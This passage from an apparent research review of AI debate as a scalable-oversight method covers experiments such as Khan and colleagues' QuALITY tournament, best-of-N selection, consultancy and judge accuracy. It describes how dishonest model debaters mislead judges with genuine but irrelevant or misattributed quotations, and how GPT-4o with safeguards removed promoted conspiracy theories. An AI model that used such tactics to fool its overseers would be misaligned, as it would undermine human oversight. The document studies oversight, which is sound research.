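Whether people believed the answer they defended made almost no difference to how persuasive they were (50% versus 48%), but whether the answer was true did (65% versus 33%). The least persuasive people were those defending a false answer that they had themselves rejected, which is the closest case to lying. With only 123 conversations, the interaction between belief and truth is uncertain (p = 0.051).

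### Honest and dishonest debaters in invented worlds

A small experiment with fictional worlds returned to questions with right answers. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents and prepared 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a state's economy relative to its rival's. The right answer was that the blockade had strengthened it, because the state learned to smelt iron while the rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The argument for the wrong answer was that switching to iron in a hurry was costly and the rival still held the mountain passes.

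Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model, read the description and debated for three rounds, each arguing for a different answer. The judge, either a third copy or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, had not read the description but could ask an oracle whether the text supported particular claims from the debate. The oracle was another copy of the 70B model that had the description and could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The experimenter ran three debates on each question, 318 in total, and had the judges decide the same debates with different numbers of oracle questions.

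| Oracle questions allowed | Accuracy of 70B judge | Accuracy of 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 81.4% |
| 1 | 91.2% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 90.6% | 73.9% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| 20 | 100% (39 debates) | no result |

With no oracle, the honest side leads by about 685 Elo points under the larger judge and about 256 under the smaller one. Both judges evaluated the same debates, so this starting lead depends on the judge as well as on the debaters.

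An accuracy of 98% is surprisingly high for a judge that knows nothing about the world under discussion. The honest arguments may have been much better, but the right answers may also have looked right even without a debate. In the blockade example, the right answer cites specific figures and the wrong one cites none. The experimenter did not report how often the judges would have picked the right answer without reading a debate, so it is hard to say how much of the honest side's lead came from its arguments.

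Surprisingly, judging was less accurate with a little checking than with none. The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without the oracle and incorrectly with it. In about 60% of the 70B judge's cases, it had checked a true or roughly true claim by the honest debater, and the oracle had denied it. For example, one claim was that an organisation had paid a penalty "without dispute". The oracle answered "no", but it should have answered "not addressed", because the text confirmed the payment and did not mention a dispute.

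In about 80% of its cases, the 8B judge failed in another way. It asked the oracle to check a claim by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, then took the "yes" as support for the whole argument. In the blockade debate, for example, a judge could confirm that the rival still held the passes without learning which economy had gained.

A better oracle would fix the wrong denials, but not the irrelevant confirmations. The quotation checker in Khan and colleagues' 2024 reading-comprehension tournament, where the honest side also started ahead, has the same limit, because it confirms that the words are in the story but not that they are relevant. More questions may help, since the 70B judge made no mistakes when it had 20, but with only 39 debates, its true error rate could still be as high as about 7%. The 8B judge's drop from no questions to one amounts to nine debates and could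 be chance.

### How much of the lead the judge supplies

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, included the missing comparison, a judge that hears no arguments at all. They measure the "agent score difference",

ASD = log p⊤ − log p⊥,

where p⊤ is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after a model has argued for it, and p⊥ is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the model has argued for that one instead. If a judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A positive score means that a model which wants to be believed does better by telling the truth.

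The experiment used 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and a variant of the score that runs from −2 to 2. The score was 1.24 with no arguments and 1.38 or 1.42, depending on the number of turns, after debates in which both sides argued simultaneously. The judge's average confidence in the right answer therefore rose from 81% to about 85%. Debate helped, but most of the honest side's lead came from the judge's own understanding of the problems. In consultancy, the score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37, so asking questions again left a weak judge worse off.

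The honest side can win most debates and still do worse than it would have without debating. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the honest side won 79% of the debates, but the judge had picked the right answer 85% of the time before the debate, although that drop was not statistically significant. With Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, as the judge, accuracy fell from 72% to 48%. Human judges, about half of whom the researchers had selected for holding a false belief about the topic, improved from 41% to 58%.

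In experiments by Jones and colleagues, language models tried to change people's answers, and the advantage of arguing for the truth depended on how confident the listener was at the start. It was almost zero with listeners who were 50% confident, but about 17 percentage points with listeners who were 90% confident. Nearly all of this advantage came from people who were confident and right, who were harder to mislead. Confidence did much less to help people who were wrong resist persuasion. This suggests that a falsehood is harder to defend when the judge already has good reasons to reject it, which is when oversight needs debate least.

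### Models that will not argue, or have not learned to

Developers train chatbots to be helpful and honest, which could by itself produce a truth advantage. A model may refuse to defend a falsehood, give up halfway, or defend it badly because it has had little practice. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that results like theirs depend on the assumption that current models can simulate dishonesty "reasonably well". The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues made debaters follow a consistent line on the wider topic, because the researchers expected that models tuned for truthfulness would otherwise drift towards a shared position.

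The clearest evidence on whether reluctance to argue for falsehoods makes a model less persuasive comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false. When the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 after arguments for the theory and fell by 12.1 after arguments against it. With ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. Neither version was significantly more persuasive when arguing against the theories than for them. Removing the safeguards made little difference, so reluctance does not seem to have made GPT-4o less persuasive.

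GPT-5.2, by contrast, complied with only 21% of the requests to promote a theory and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Taken alone, that change would suggest that truth has an enormous advantage, even though in most conversations the model did not argue for the falsehood.

Concessions explain less of the gap that Jones and colleagues found between true and false answers. Their models conceded in 8% of conversations where they had to defend a false answer and in only one of 1,467 where they defended a true one. But the gap was widest in each participant's first conversation, where models persuaded 82% of people of true answers and 60% of false ones. Models conceded in about 2% of the false-answer conversations there, far too few to account for the gap. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations and still did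 better with true answers, by 78% to 63%, although this difference was only borderline significant. A model can also argue weakly without conceding, which a count of concessions would miss.

Costello and colleagues also found that telling ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its effect in favour of conspiracy theories from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect against them stayed at about 11. Some of the drop came from refusals, but when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was still only 64% of what it had been. Lying is easy for a debater that can invent evidence unchecked. An honest opponent might impose a similar restriction by exposing invented evidence, but these conversations involved only one model, so they cannot show how well that works.

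To separate the explanations, an experimenter could start with a model that has no safeguards against arguing for falsehoods and train it equally hard to win on both sides. The gap was due to unwillingness if it closes when the safeguards are removed, and to lack of practice if it closes only during training. If it survives both, against an equally trained opponent, that would be good evidence that false claims are inherently harder to defend. Prompting a model to mislead, as some training experiments do, addresses at most its willingness. Fictional worlds would be useful because the experimenter could write two versions of each, with the same answer right in one and wrong in the other, so that the answer's surface plausibility cancels out. None of the experiments above did all of this.

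The distinction also affects how to interpret results from best-of-N sampling. Suppose a model always argues at full strength for true answers, but does so for false ones in only half of its attempts. If a scoring model picks the best of four attempts, the dishonest side has a full-strength argument 94% of the time. Its win rate would rise faster than the honest side's, and optimization would seem to favour lying, even though it had only filtered out attempts below full strength.

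## Best-of-N experiments in which the judge cannot read the source

The best-known evidence that optimization favours the honest side comes from Khan and colleagues (2024). Their debaters wrote several versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive one, and judges who had not read the source became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Later experiments reused the design. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on the same kind of question, and *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) used the same questions and measures of success. The original study is good evidence that competent debaters help a judge more than weak ones do, but much weaker evidence about what extra samples add once a model already argues well.

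### The tournament

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test about long texts. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator answered correctly with unlimited time but fewer than half answered correctly after 45 seconds with the text. Each question has four possible answers, and the debaters argued over the right one and the wrong one that annotators considered most tempting. Using the most tempting wrong answer made the debaters less likely to concede, because a 7,000-token story usually contains something that seems to support it.

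The tournament's twenty debaters were seven versions each of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3. The versions differed in N, which ran from 1 to 32, and in whether a critic helped revise the draft. To score a candidate argument, the experimenters added it to the transcript and asked GPT-4-Turbo which answer was more likely to be right. The score was the log-probability that GPT-4-Turbo gave to the debater's answer. Because the opponent's argument for the same round did not exist yet, the experimenters used a placeholder in which the opponent merely asserts that its answer is best.

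Khan and colleagues ran a four-round Swiss-style tournament, in which debaters meet opponents with similar records. This took 40 matches, compared with the 190 needed for every debater to meet every other. Each match covered 291 questions, with the sides swapped halfway. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, and the researchers used the win rates to calculate an Elo rating for each debater. To measure the judge's accuracy, they then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions.

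Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for correct answers, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Judge accuracy also rose with the debaters' ratings. It was lower when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates, but it still rose with the ratings. The table shows the main comparison, in which GPT-4-Turbo debated with N = 16.

| | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
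|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A GPT-4-Turbo judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between guessing and reading the story.

Debate's benefit over consultancy does not depend on optimization. In a small replication on short stories, Fleming skipped selection for persuasiveness to save compute and still found that debate helped. The table's comparison of debate with consultancy is therefore evidence that having an opponent helps, and only the trend across debaters is evidence about whether stronger optimization helps the honest side.

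### How much the extra samples contributed

The trend across the 20 debaters combines differences between base models with differences in N for the same base model. Khan and colleagues report that the base model was the best predictor of persuasiveness. Their appendix lists the win rate in every match, so the two kinds of difference can be separated. The table shows matches between versions of the same model that differed only in N.

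| Base model | Values of N | Wins for larger N, GPT-4-Turbo judge | Claude 2.1 judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4 against 1 | 62.1% | 63.5% | 59.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16 against 1 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| Claude 2.1 | 4 against 1 | 59.9% | 58.5% | 54.9% |
| Claude 2.1 | 16 against 4 | 55.6% | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 against 4 | 53.4% | 52.4% | 53.4% |
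| GPT-4-Turbo | 32 against 16 | 49.5% | 49.1% | 50.3% |

Best-of-N selection made debaters more persuasive, and much of the gain carried over to judges that were not used in the scoring. Better base models gained less. Under the GPT-4-Turbo judge, going from N = 1 to N = 16 raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's rating by about 214 Elo points. Chaining matches together gives gains of roughly 110 points for Claude 2.1 and 80 for GPT-4-Turbo.

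With N = 1, GPT-4-Turbo was more than 300 points ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo but only about 57 ahead of Claude 2.1. So the base model mattered more than N mainly because GPT-3.5-Turbo was so weak. For the two stronger models, a larger N could outweigh the difference between models. Under the GPT-4-Turbo judge, Claude 2.1 with N = 16 finished fourth, ahead of GPT-4-Turbo with N = 1, which finished eleventh.

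GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving at around N = 8 to 16. Khan and colleagues suggest that the step to N = 32 failed to help because they also raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.0, which may have made the arguments too varied. That cannot be the whole explanation, because N = 16 beat N = 8 in only 50.4% of debates, and both used a temperature of 0.8.

These win rates average over both sides, so they show that selection makes a model more persuasive but not which side gains more. To address that, Khan and colleagues chart judge accuracy against win rate. Accuracy still rises with win rate in a chart that leaves out GPT-3.5-Turbo and the debaters that used a critic, so the trend is not due only to one very weak model. But the remaining points come from two base models, and the differences between those models contribute to the slope.

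A rough calculation suggests that an effect of N within GPT-4-Turbo would be hard to detect. An accuracy of 76% in self-play means that the honest side leads by about 200 Elo points. GPT-4-Turbo gained 80 Elo points from selection. If that was the average of a 90-point gain on the honest side and a 70-point gain on the dishonest side, the honest side would have led by 180 points at N = 1, and the judge would have been right 74% of the time. With 400 questions, the standard error of a single accuracy figure is about 2 percentage points, as large as the effect. The effect would have been equally hard to detect if the dishonest side had gained 90 Elo points and the honest side 70.

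Arnesen and colleagues similarly describe the relationship between skill and accuracy in this experiment as ambiguous for debaters at the level of GPT-4. The three best versions of GPT-4-Turbo had almost the same skill rating, so comparing them reveals little about how accuracy changes with skill.

Some upward trend is also almost inevitable in this set-up, because the judge starts by guessing. Accuracy stays near 50% if both debaters are too weak to find relevant passages, and it almost has to rise once they can find them. The rise from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4-Turbo fits this explanation. We cannot infer from it how accuracy changes when both debaters already find the relevant passages and extra compute goes into presenting them.

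### Why consultancy got worse

With consultants, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as N grew. Consultants arguing for wrong answers gained persuasiveness faster than those arguing for right answers. Khan and colleagues suspect that ordinary chatbot training had already taught the models to argue well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones, so best-of-N selection had more room to improve the arguments for incorrect answers.

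That explanation should also apply to debaters, and there are signs that it does. When the scoring model rated 16 candidate arguments, the gap between the best and the worst was much larger for the dishonest debater, and a side whose attempts vary more in quality gains more from picking the best one. Yet the truth advantage in debate grew. One possible reason is that a gain against the placeholder is partly lost when a real opponent answers. In debate, unlike in consultancy, an honest opponent can quote the passage that the dishonest argument left out.

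The judge's gullibility also explains part of the decline. Arnesen and colleagues report that the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of Arnesen's co-authors gives about the same figure and calls the judge far too exploitable.

A judge that agrees with nearly every consultant cannot be accurate, because the consultant is wrong in half of the runs. Let c be the share of correct consultants that the judge believes and i the share of incorrect ones. The judge's rate of agreement is a = (c + i)/2, and its accuracy is (c + 1 − i)/2. For a given a above one half, accuracy is highest when the judge believes every correct consultant, so that c = 1 and i = 2a − 1. Accuracy is then 1.5 − a. At 90% agreement, the judge can be right at most 60% of the time, however good the correct consultants are, and at 100%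 agreement it is right half of the time.

Once the judge believes most of what it hears, making consultants more persuasive must eventually reduce its accuracy. This need not happen in debate, because the judge always has to reject one side. Accuracy did rise in debate and fall in consultancy, but the difference would have been smaller with a more sceptical judge. When Arnesen and colleagues trained a better-calibrated judge for their own experiment, accuracy in consultancy showed no clear trend.

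Two smaller results support the same conclusion. In consultancy, extra rounds helped because the judge asked more questions and became less willing to believe consultants, honest or dishonest. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts from the GPT-4-Turbo judge raised accuracy by 4 points in debate but slightly lowered it in consultancy. Voting removes random errors, but the judge's errors in consultancy were mostly systematic.

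### Why verified quotes make honesty cheap

The program that verified quotations checked only whether the quoted words appeared in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. This check probably explains more of the honest side's success than any other part of the design.

In one debate, the question was what a girl called Teena does in the first two chapters. The right answer was that she joins her friend Eddie on a hike to look for uranium, and they find nothing and have lunch. The wrong answer was that Eddie teaches her about isotopes on the hike. The dishonest debater had genuine quotations in which Eddie explains how a reactor produces isotopes. The honest debater replied that this conversation takes place later, over dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. The dishonest debater answered only that the timing did not matter much, and the human judge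 sided with the honest debater.

The honest debater had to read a story it already had, find one line and copy it. The judge didn't need to read the story, because the program verified the line. The dishonest debater had to find real passages that seemed to support something false, and a story contains a limited number of those. It also couldn't easily build an obfuscated argument, because a passage settles a dispute about the plot after one or two steps. Under these conditions, arguing honestly takes little work, and the work grows with the length of the text, not with the opponent's ingenuity.

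Khan and colleagues compared three kinds of debate, all with GPT-4-Turbo and N = 16. In the first, debaters could use both quotations and their own words, as in the main experiment. When they could use only their own words, accuracy fell because the dishonest side could invent things. When they could use only quotations, accuracy was much higher than in the main experiment. Letting debaters use their own words therefore helped the dishonest side on balance, but the researchers still allowed it because it makes debates easier for people to read and is closer to how people use language models.

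This result may change what the tournament trend means, because stronger debaters and debaters with selection or a critic also used more verified quotations. Extra samples should favor the honest side if they mostly help a debater find better quotations, since that side has better ones to find, but should favor the dishonest side if they mostly improve wording. Khan and colleagues varied the quotations only at N = 16, so nobody knows whether accuracy would still rise with N if debaters had to rely on their own words. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* recommends hidden-text debates on the grounds that the outcome depends on the quality of the arguments and hence on reasoning skill. The results under the three conditions suggest that the outcome depends at least as much on which side has the better passage to quote.

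The check works only if the judge takes it into account. Khan and colleagues found that, with their first prompts, the GPT-4-Turbo judge gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones. Relabelling one side's genuine quotations as unverified barely changed the verdicts. After they made the prompt's instructions stricter, relabelling the dishonest side's quotations raised accuracy, and relabelling the honest side's lowered it.

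Even a vigilant judge can choose the wrong answer when a quotation is genuine but ambiguous. Another debate concerned what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, two disguised aliens tell each other their business. Paul is looking into a supply of human meat, and the narrator is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The honest debater quoted the line about meat, and the dishonest one quoted the line about tourists and attributed it to Paul. Both quotations passed the check, because the program checks only the words, not who said them. The honest debater repeated its quotation in all three rounds, although a few more words from the story would have shown who was speaking. The judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

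Arguing for the right answer is harder when no passage can be quoted to show it. In about a quarter of the debates that human judges got wrong, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required a large inference from the text. Khan and colleagues expect useful forms of debate to rely on verifiable evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. They leave open how well this would work when the evidence is a whole scientific literature, or when a model relies on knowledge that it cannot trace to a source.

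The team's earlier attempts, which hid no text from the judge, were discouraging. When GPT-4 both debated and judged questions from ten standard tests, it was less accurate than when it answered them directly, except on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Claude 2, a weaker judge, did not improve either when it read debates between two copies of GPT-4. Valentine, a co-author, considers these results weak evidence against debate, because the team tried for only a few weeks and did no training. Valentine thinks the transcript mostly added noise when the judge already knew the answer, and that when the judge didn't know it, the debaters usually didn't know enough to make a valid argument. Valentine also points out that the team tested its main result, that accuracy rises with the debaters' ratings, only on QuALITY.

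### Longer debates

Extra rounds also give both sides more compute, and they should benefit the honest side if refuting lies is easier than telling them. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds between GPT-4-Turbo debaters with N = 16. Accuracy stayed about the same with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, but fell markedly after the second round with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, but the main experiments used three so that each side could criticize its opponent and then defend itself.

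It is unclear which side the extra rounds helped. Since accuracy did not rise, Khan and colleagues infer that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on. The best-of-N scores suggest the opposite, because GPT-4-Turbo scored the dishonest debater's candidates lower in later rounds and the honest debater's higher. The placeholder may explain the difference, since the scores do not reflect what the opponent is about to say. Or the honest debater may run out of good material, as it often repeated a quotation in later rounds when it could have presented a new one.

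A longer transcript also gives a weak judge more to keep track of, so arguments that would help a careful reader may make the judge less accurate, whichever side they come from. The result for GPT-3.5-Turbo suggests that extra debate can hurt a weak judge's accuracy even when the evidence has been checked against the source text. This matters for oversight because the judge is supposed to be the weaker party.

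### Human judges

For the human trial, Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and kept 21, choosing them by how often they agreed with the others and how well they explained their verdicts. They did not select on accuracy, because in real use nobody would know the right answers. The judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Each judge worked in one format where they only read the finished transcript and another where they could ask questions after each round. Debate beat consultancy in both formats (p = 0.001 without questions and p = 0.048 with them), and asking questions made no difference to accuracy in debate.

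The judges could tell fairly well when they were right. In debates without questions, discarding every verdict given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the verdicts, and 94% of those were correct. Pooling up to six verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%, so most of the errors were not shared by all judges. But each judge read a newly generated debate, so the gain could come from averaging out random variation in the arguments as much as mistakes by the judges.

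These results don't test the effect of optimization, because every debater in the final trial used N = 16. The first pilot experiment used an older GPT-4 with no selection, and later pilots used GPT-4-Turbo with N = 4 or a critic. Across the pilots and the final trial, human accuracy in debates without questions stayed between 86% and 92%. This suggests that human judges could do about as well when the debaters used no selection, but the pilots cannot rule out a small effect of N, because the questions, prompts and word limits also changed.

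Human judges were less accurate with weaker debaters than in any of the experiments with GPT-4. A separate experiment collected 519 human verdicts on debates between copies of Claude 2.1 with N = 4 and between copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo with N = 16. Averaged over the model judges, Claude 2.1 had a rating of 79 and GPT-3.5-Turbo −60, compared with 141 for GPT-4-Turbo with N = 16. Human accuracy was almost the same for the two weaker debaters, even though the gap between their ratings was more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Human and model judges evidently find different things persuasive, and a rating based on one kind of judge is a poor guide to how useful a debater is to the other.

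Khan and colleagues also read all 161 cases in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In the debates, the most common problem was that the honest side chose its quotations badly (67%), and in 26% it failed to respond properly to its opponent. In consultancy, the main problem was that the judge could not get the decisive passage out of a consultant who had reason to hide it (74%). For example, one consultant had to argue that nobody in a town knew a certain man because he was using a false name, when he was in fact a visitor from another star system. The judge asked whether he might be one, but the consultant never quoted the passage in which the visitors mention their travels.

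Khan and colleagues conclude from the errors in debate that the debaters were the bottleneck, so better ones would raise accuracy further. That may be true, but they examined only debates that the honest side lost, where we would expect to find weak honest arguments. They did not check how often the dishonest side missed a better quotation in the debates that the honest side won. Stronger debaters would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, and we could predict which side would gain more only by comparing how often each side makes them.

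### Whether best-of-N can stand in for training

Developers would use debate to train an AI system, but Khan and colleagues trained none of the debaters in their tournament. Co-authors Khan and Valentine have defended best-of-N as a substitute for training. In *All of Akbir Khan's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum posts, Khan calls it "a really good approximation" of what reinforcement learning does to a model. Valentine more cautiously compares it to a moderate amount of reinforcement learning, and says that real training would apply far more optimization pressure and spread the debaters' ratings more widely.

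Best-of-N put only modest optimization pressure on GPT-4-Turbo. At N = 32, the best-of-N formula gives a divergence of about 2.5 nats per argument, and the ratings had already stopped rising. With the gain from N = 1 to N = 16, the model would beat the same model without selection in about 61% of debates. A training run that produced so little improvement would be weak evidence about what happens when debaters learn to exploit a judge.

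Arcadia Alignment takes the more defensible position that success with best-of-N is necessary but not sufficient for success with training. If selecting persuasive arguments makes results worse, there is little reason to spend money on training with the same rules. Even if selection improves results, training might uncover tricks that a few dozen samples would not contain. Arcadia Alignment also objects to scoring arguments against a placeholder, and in its own experiments it uses replies that the opponent actually generated. At least in the first round, scoring against a placeholder rewards arguments that sound good unopposed, whereas a debater trained on the outcome of whole debates would learn to prepare for the reply.

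The choice of scoring model also matters. When Khan and colleagues selected arguments with GPT-4-Base, a version without chatbot training, and kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell and became less closely related to the debaters' skill. They attribute this to the two models' different preferences. GPT-4-Base also strongly favoured answers in a certain position, so its scores may have been poor. In training, the judge itself supplies the reward, which removes the mismatch but also removes the small protection of optimizing against something other than the judge.

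Finally, accuracy rose with persuasiveness in an experiment that had already ruled out the easy ways of persuading the judge that the experimenters knew about. In a preliminary tournament, debaters who wrote 200 or 300 words had higher ratings than those who wrote 100, so the main experiment rejected arguments outside a range of 70 to 150 words. The experimenters also swapped the order of the answers and taught the judge to distrust unverified quotations. These precautions were sensible, because the results would have been hard to interpret without them, but a debater under heavier optimization would look for other easy ways to persuade. Valentine would not be surprised if people who knew they were arguing before a language model found strange strategies that broke the relationship between persuasiveness and accuracy. Valentine would not count such a failure heavily against debate, because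 current language models are far more vulnerable to such attacks than people are.

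## Experiments that replace weak debaters with stronger ones

In the tournament by Khan and colleagues, replacing GPT-3.5-Turbo with GPT-4-Turbo made a bigger difference than any number of extra samples, so swapping the debaters is an easy way to test debate over a wide range of skill. The results depend mostly on whether the judge lacks information or ability. Judges who cannot read the source usually become more accurate when the debaters improve. The evidence is mixed for judges who see the whole problem but are worse at solving it than the debaters, and some experiments found no trend.

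### Human debaters and GPT-4

The first experiments on reading comprehension used human debaters on both sides. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long text write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help other people, who had not read the full text, pick the right answer. The team added a round of counter-arguments in a follow-up the same year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, but the judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

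*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion, finding that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The researchers hired competitive debaters, about half of New York University's debate team, according to Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters could quote from stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge had not read. Arnesen and colleagues report that Michael's team attributed debate's advantage to the wider gap between debaters and judges and to the length of the debates, which continued until the judge chose to stop.

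Michael's team also ran debates between copies of GPT-4, but these did not help the judges. Judges were more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy with the more skilled human debaters than with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues later found the same two trends among language models. But this compares only two kinds of debater, human and GPT-4, which differ in much more than skill. GPT-4 may also have done badly partly because of its instructions, since human judges did well with GPT-4 debaters in Khan and colleagues' first pilot.

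### From stories to nine kinds of questions

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether the trend holds beyond short stories, using 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets had an information gap, meaning the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not read. The text was a story, a Wikipedia article or an expert's explanation of a hard science question. Five sets had no gap and covered school and college subjects, common misconceptions, grade-school mathematics, formal logic and the same hard science questions without the explanations. The ninth set used images, which the judge could also see.

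Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides in the main comparison, and four models judged. When the text was hidden from the judges, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better after a debate than when answering alone. All four would have done even better by reading the text.

When nothing was hidden from the judge, only GPT-3.5 gained significantly from debate (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better alone. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters because they were copies of it. The other two judges resemble a human overseeing a more capable system, and debate gave them a small benefit or none.

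To measure the effect of stronger debaters, the team rated five: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without best-of-4 selection. Each debate had only opening arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 debates between different debaters. Their Elo formula divides rating differences by 500 instead of the standard 400, so a 400-point lead means an 86% chance of winning instead of 91%.

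On the questions with a hidden text, debaters with higher ratings made the judge more accurate, and their truth advantage grew slightly. It was easiest to argue for the truth on the questions with nothing hidden, probably because a judge that can partly solve the problem already leans towards the right answer. On those questions, though, the debaters' ratings were closer together, accuracy varied less, and the truth advantage showed no clear trend, so the honest side can have a large lead that does not grow as the debaters improve.

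But the flat trend is weak evidence. The 512 debates come to only about 50 for each pair of debaters, and fewer for each type of question. Three of the five debaters were also weaker than the judge, so most of the range provides little evidence about debaters stronger than their judge. The results looked broadly similar with Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judge, except that Gemma 7B got a higher rating. In a separate test, using Gemini 1.5 Pro's only attempt at each argument instead of the best of four did not noticeably lower judge accuracy. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect either.

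### Letting the debater pick its answer

A judge can be right more often but worse at catching a model's mistakes. In open consultancy and open debate, one model argues for the answer it would have given anyway. Kenton and colleagues found that judges in open consultancy were about equally convinced by right and wrong answers. In open debate, where an opponent argued for the other answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also a few more of the right ones.

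Suppose a model is right on 84 of 100 questions, as Gemini 1.5 Pro was on the text questions with nothing hidden. If a judge in consultancy accepts 90% of its answers regardless of whether they are right, the judge is correct on about 77 questions, but its verdicts don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a judge in debate accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, it is correct on about 75. This judge is slightly less accurate, but its verdicts would reward right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. These acceptance rates are invented, but overall accuracy followed a similar pattern in the experiment. On the questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the others, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, while weaker judges were more accurate in consultancy.

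For this comparison, Kenton and colleagues reused existing debates with assigned answers and picked out the side that matched the model's own choice. The experiment therefore shows how judges respond to a model's mistakes, but not whether stronger models would defend those mistakes better.

### Mathematics problems and trained judges

A small replication tested only grade-school mathematics. The researchers generated 100 wrong answers with plausible-looking solutions and paired each with the right answer. Seven models, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for one side or the other in a single round, so no debater could answer its opponent. Four models judged. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate, so the replication did not reproduce the positive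 trend from the hidden-text experiments. With one round and 100 questions, it could easily have missed a modest effect.

*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, a 2024 post by George and colleagues, is more encouraging. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions on subjects such as chemistry and law, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet pick the most tempting of the nine wrong answers to each question. They then trained each judge on 500 debates with known answers. For comparison, they trained a "blind" judge on the same questions and answers without the debates. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 new questions.

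| Debaters | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (blind judge) | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| Copies of the judge's base model | 69.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o, best of 4 | 75.2% | 79.8% |

Accuracy rose with every step down the table, although some of the increases are small enough to be chance. Debates between copies of GPT-4o brought the smaller GPT-4o mini almost to the 79.8% accuracy of a blind GPT-4o judge. Accuracy also rose with the debaters' Elo ratings across a wider set of models.

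Without training, GPT-3.5 judged no more accurately than the blind judge, whichever model debated. Training it on debates from models of mixed strength also failed, presumably because it learned to ignore the debates. One commenter suggested that a judge trained on GPT-4o's debates might do worse with weaker debaters because their debates look unfamiliar, which alone would make accuracy rise with debater strength. A member of the team replied that the trend would look about the same if each debater had a judge trained on its own debates. That would answer most of the objection, but the post does not show the results. Training a judge also requires questions with known answers, so the training would have to carry over to questions that nobody can yet answer.

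*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested more combinations of debaters and judges, using questions about common misconceptions. The results fit the earlier finding that better models can make judges more accurate. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, debate was the most successful of the paper's four kinds of oversight at a given gap in Elo ratings. But all four succeeded less often as the system under oversight became stronger, so better debaters can help a given judge even as oversight becomes less likely to succeed.

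### Why a reasoning gap can remove the benefit

Under a reasoning gap, the judge has no quotation to check and must decide whether an argument is valid, which it is bad at.
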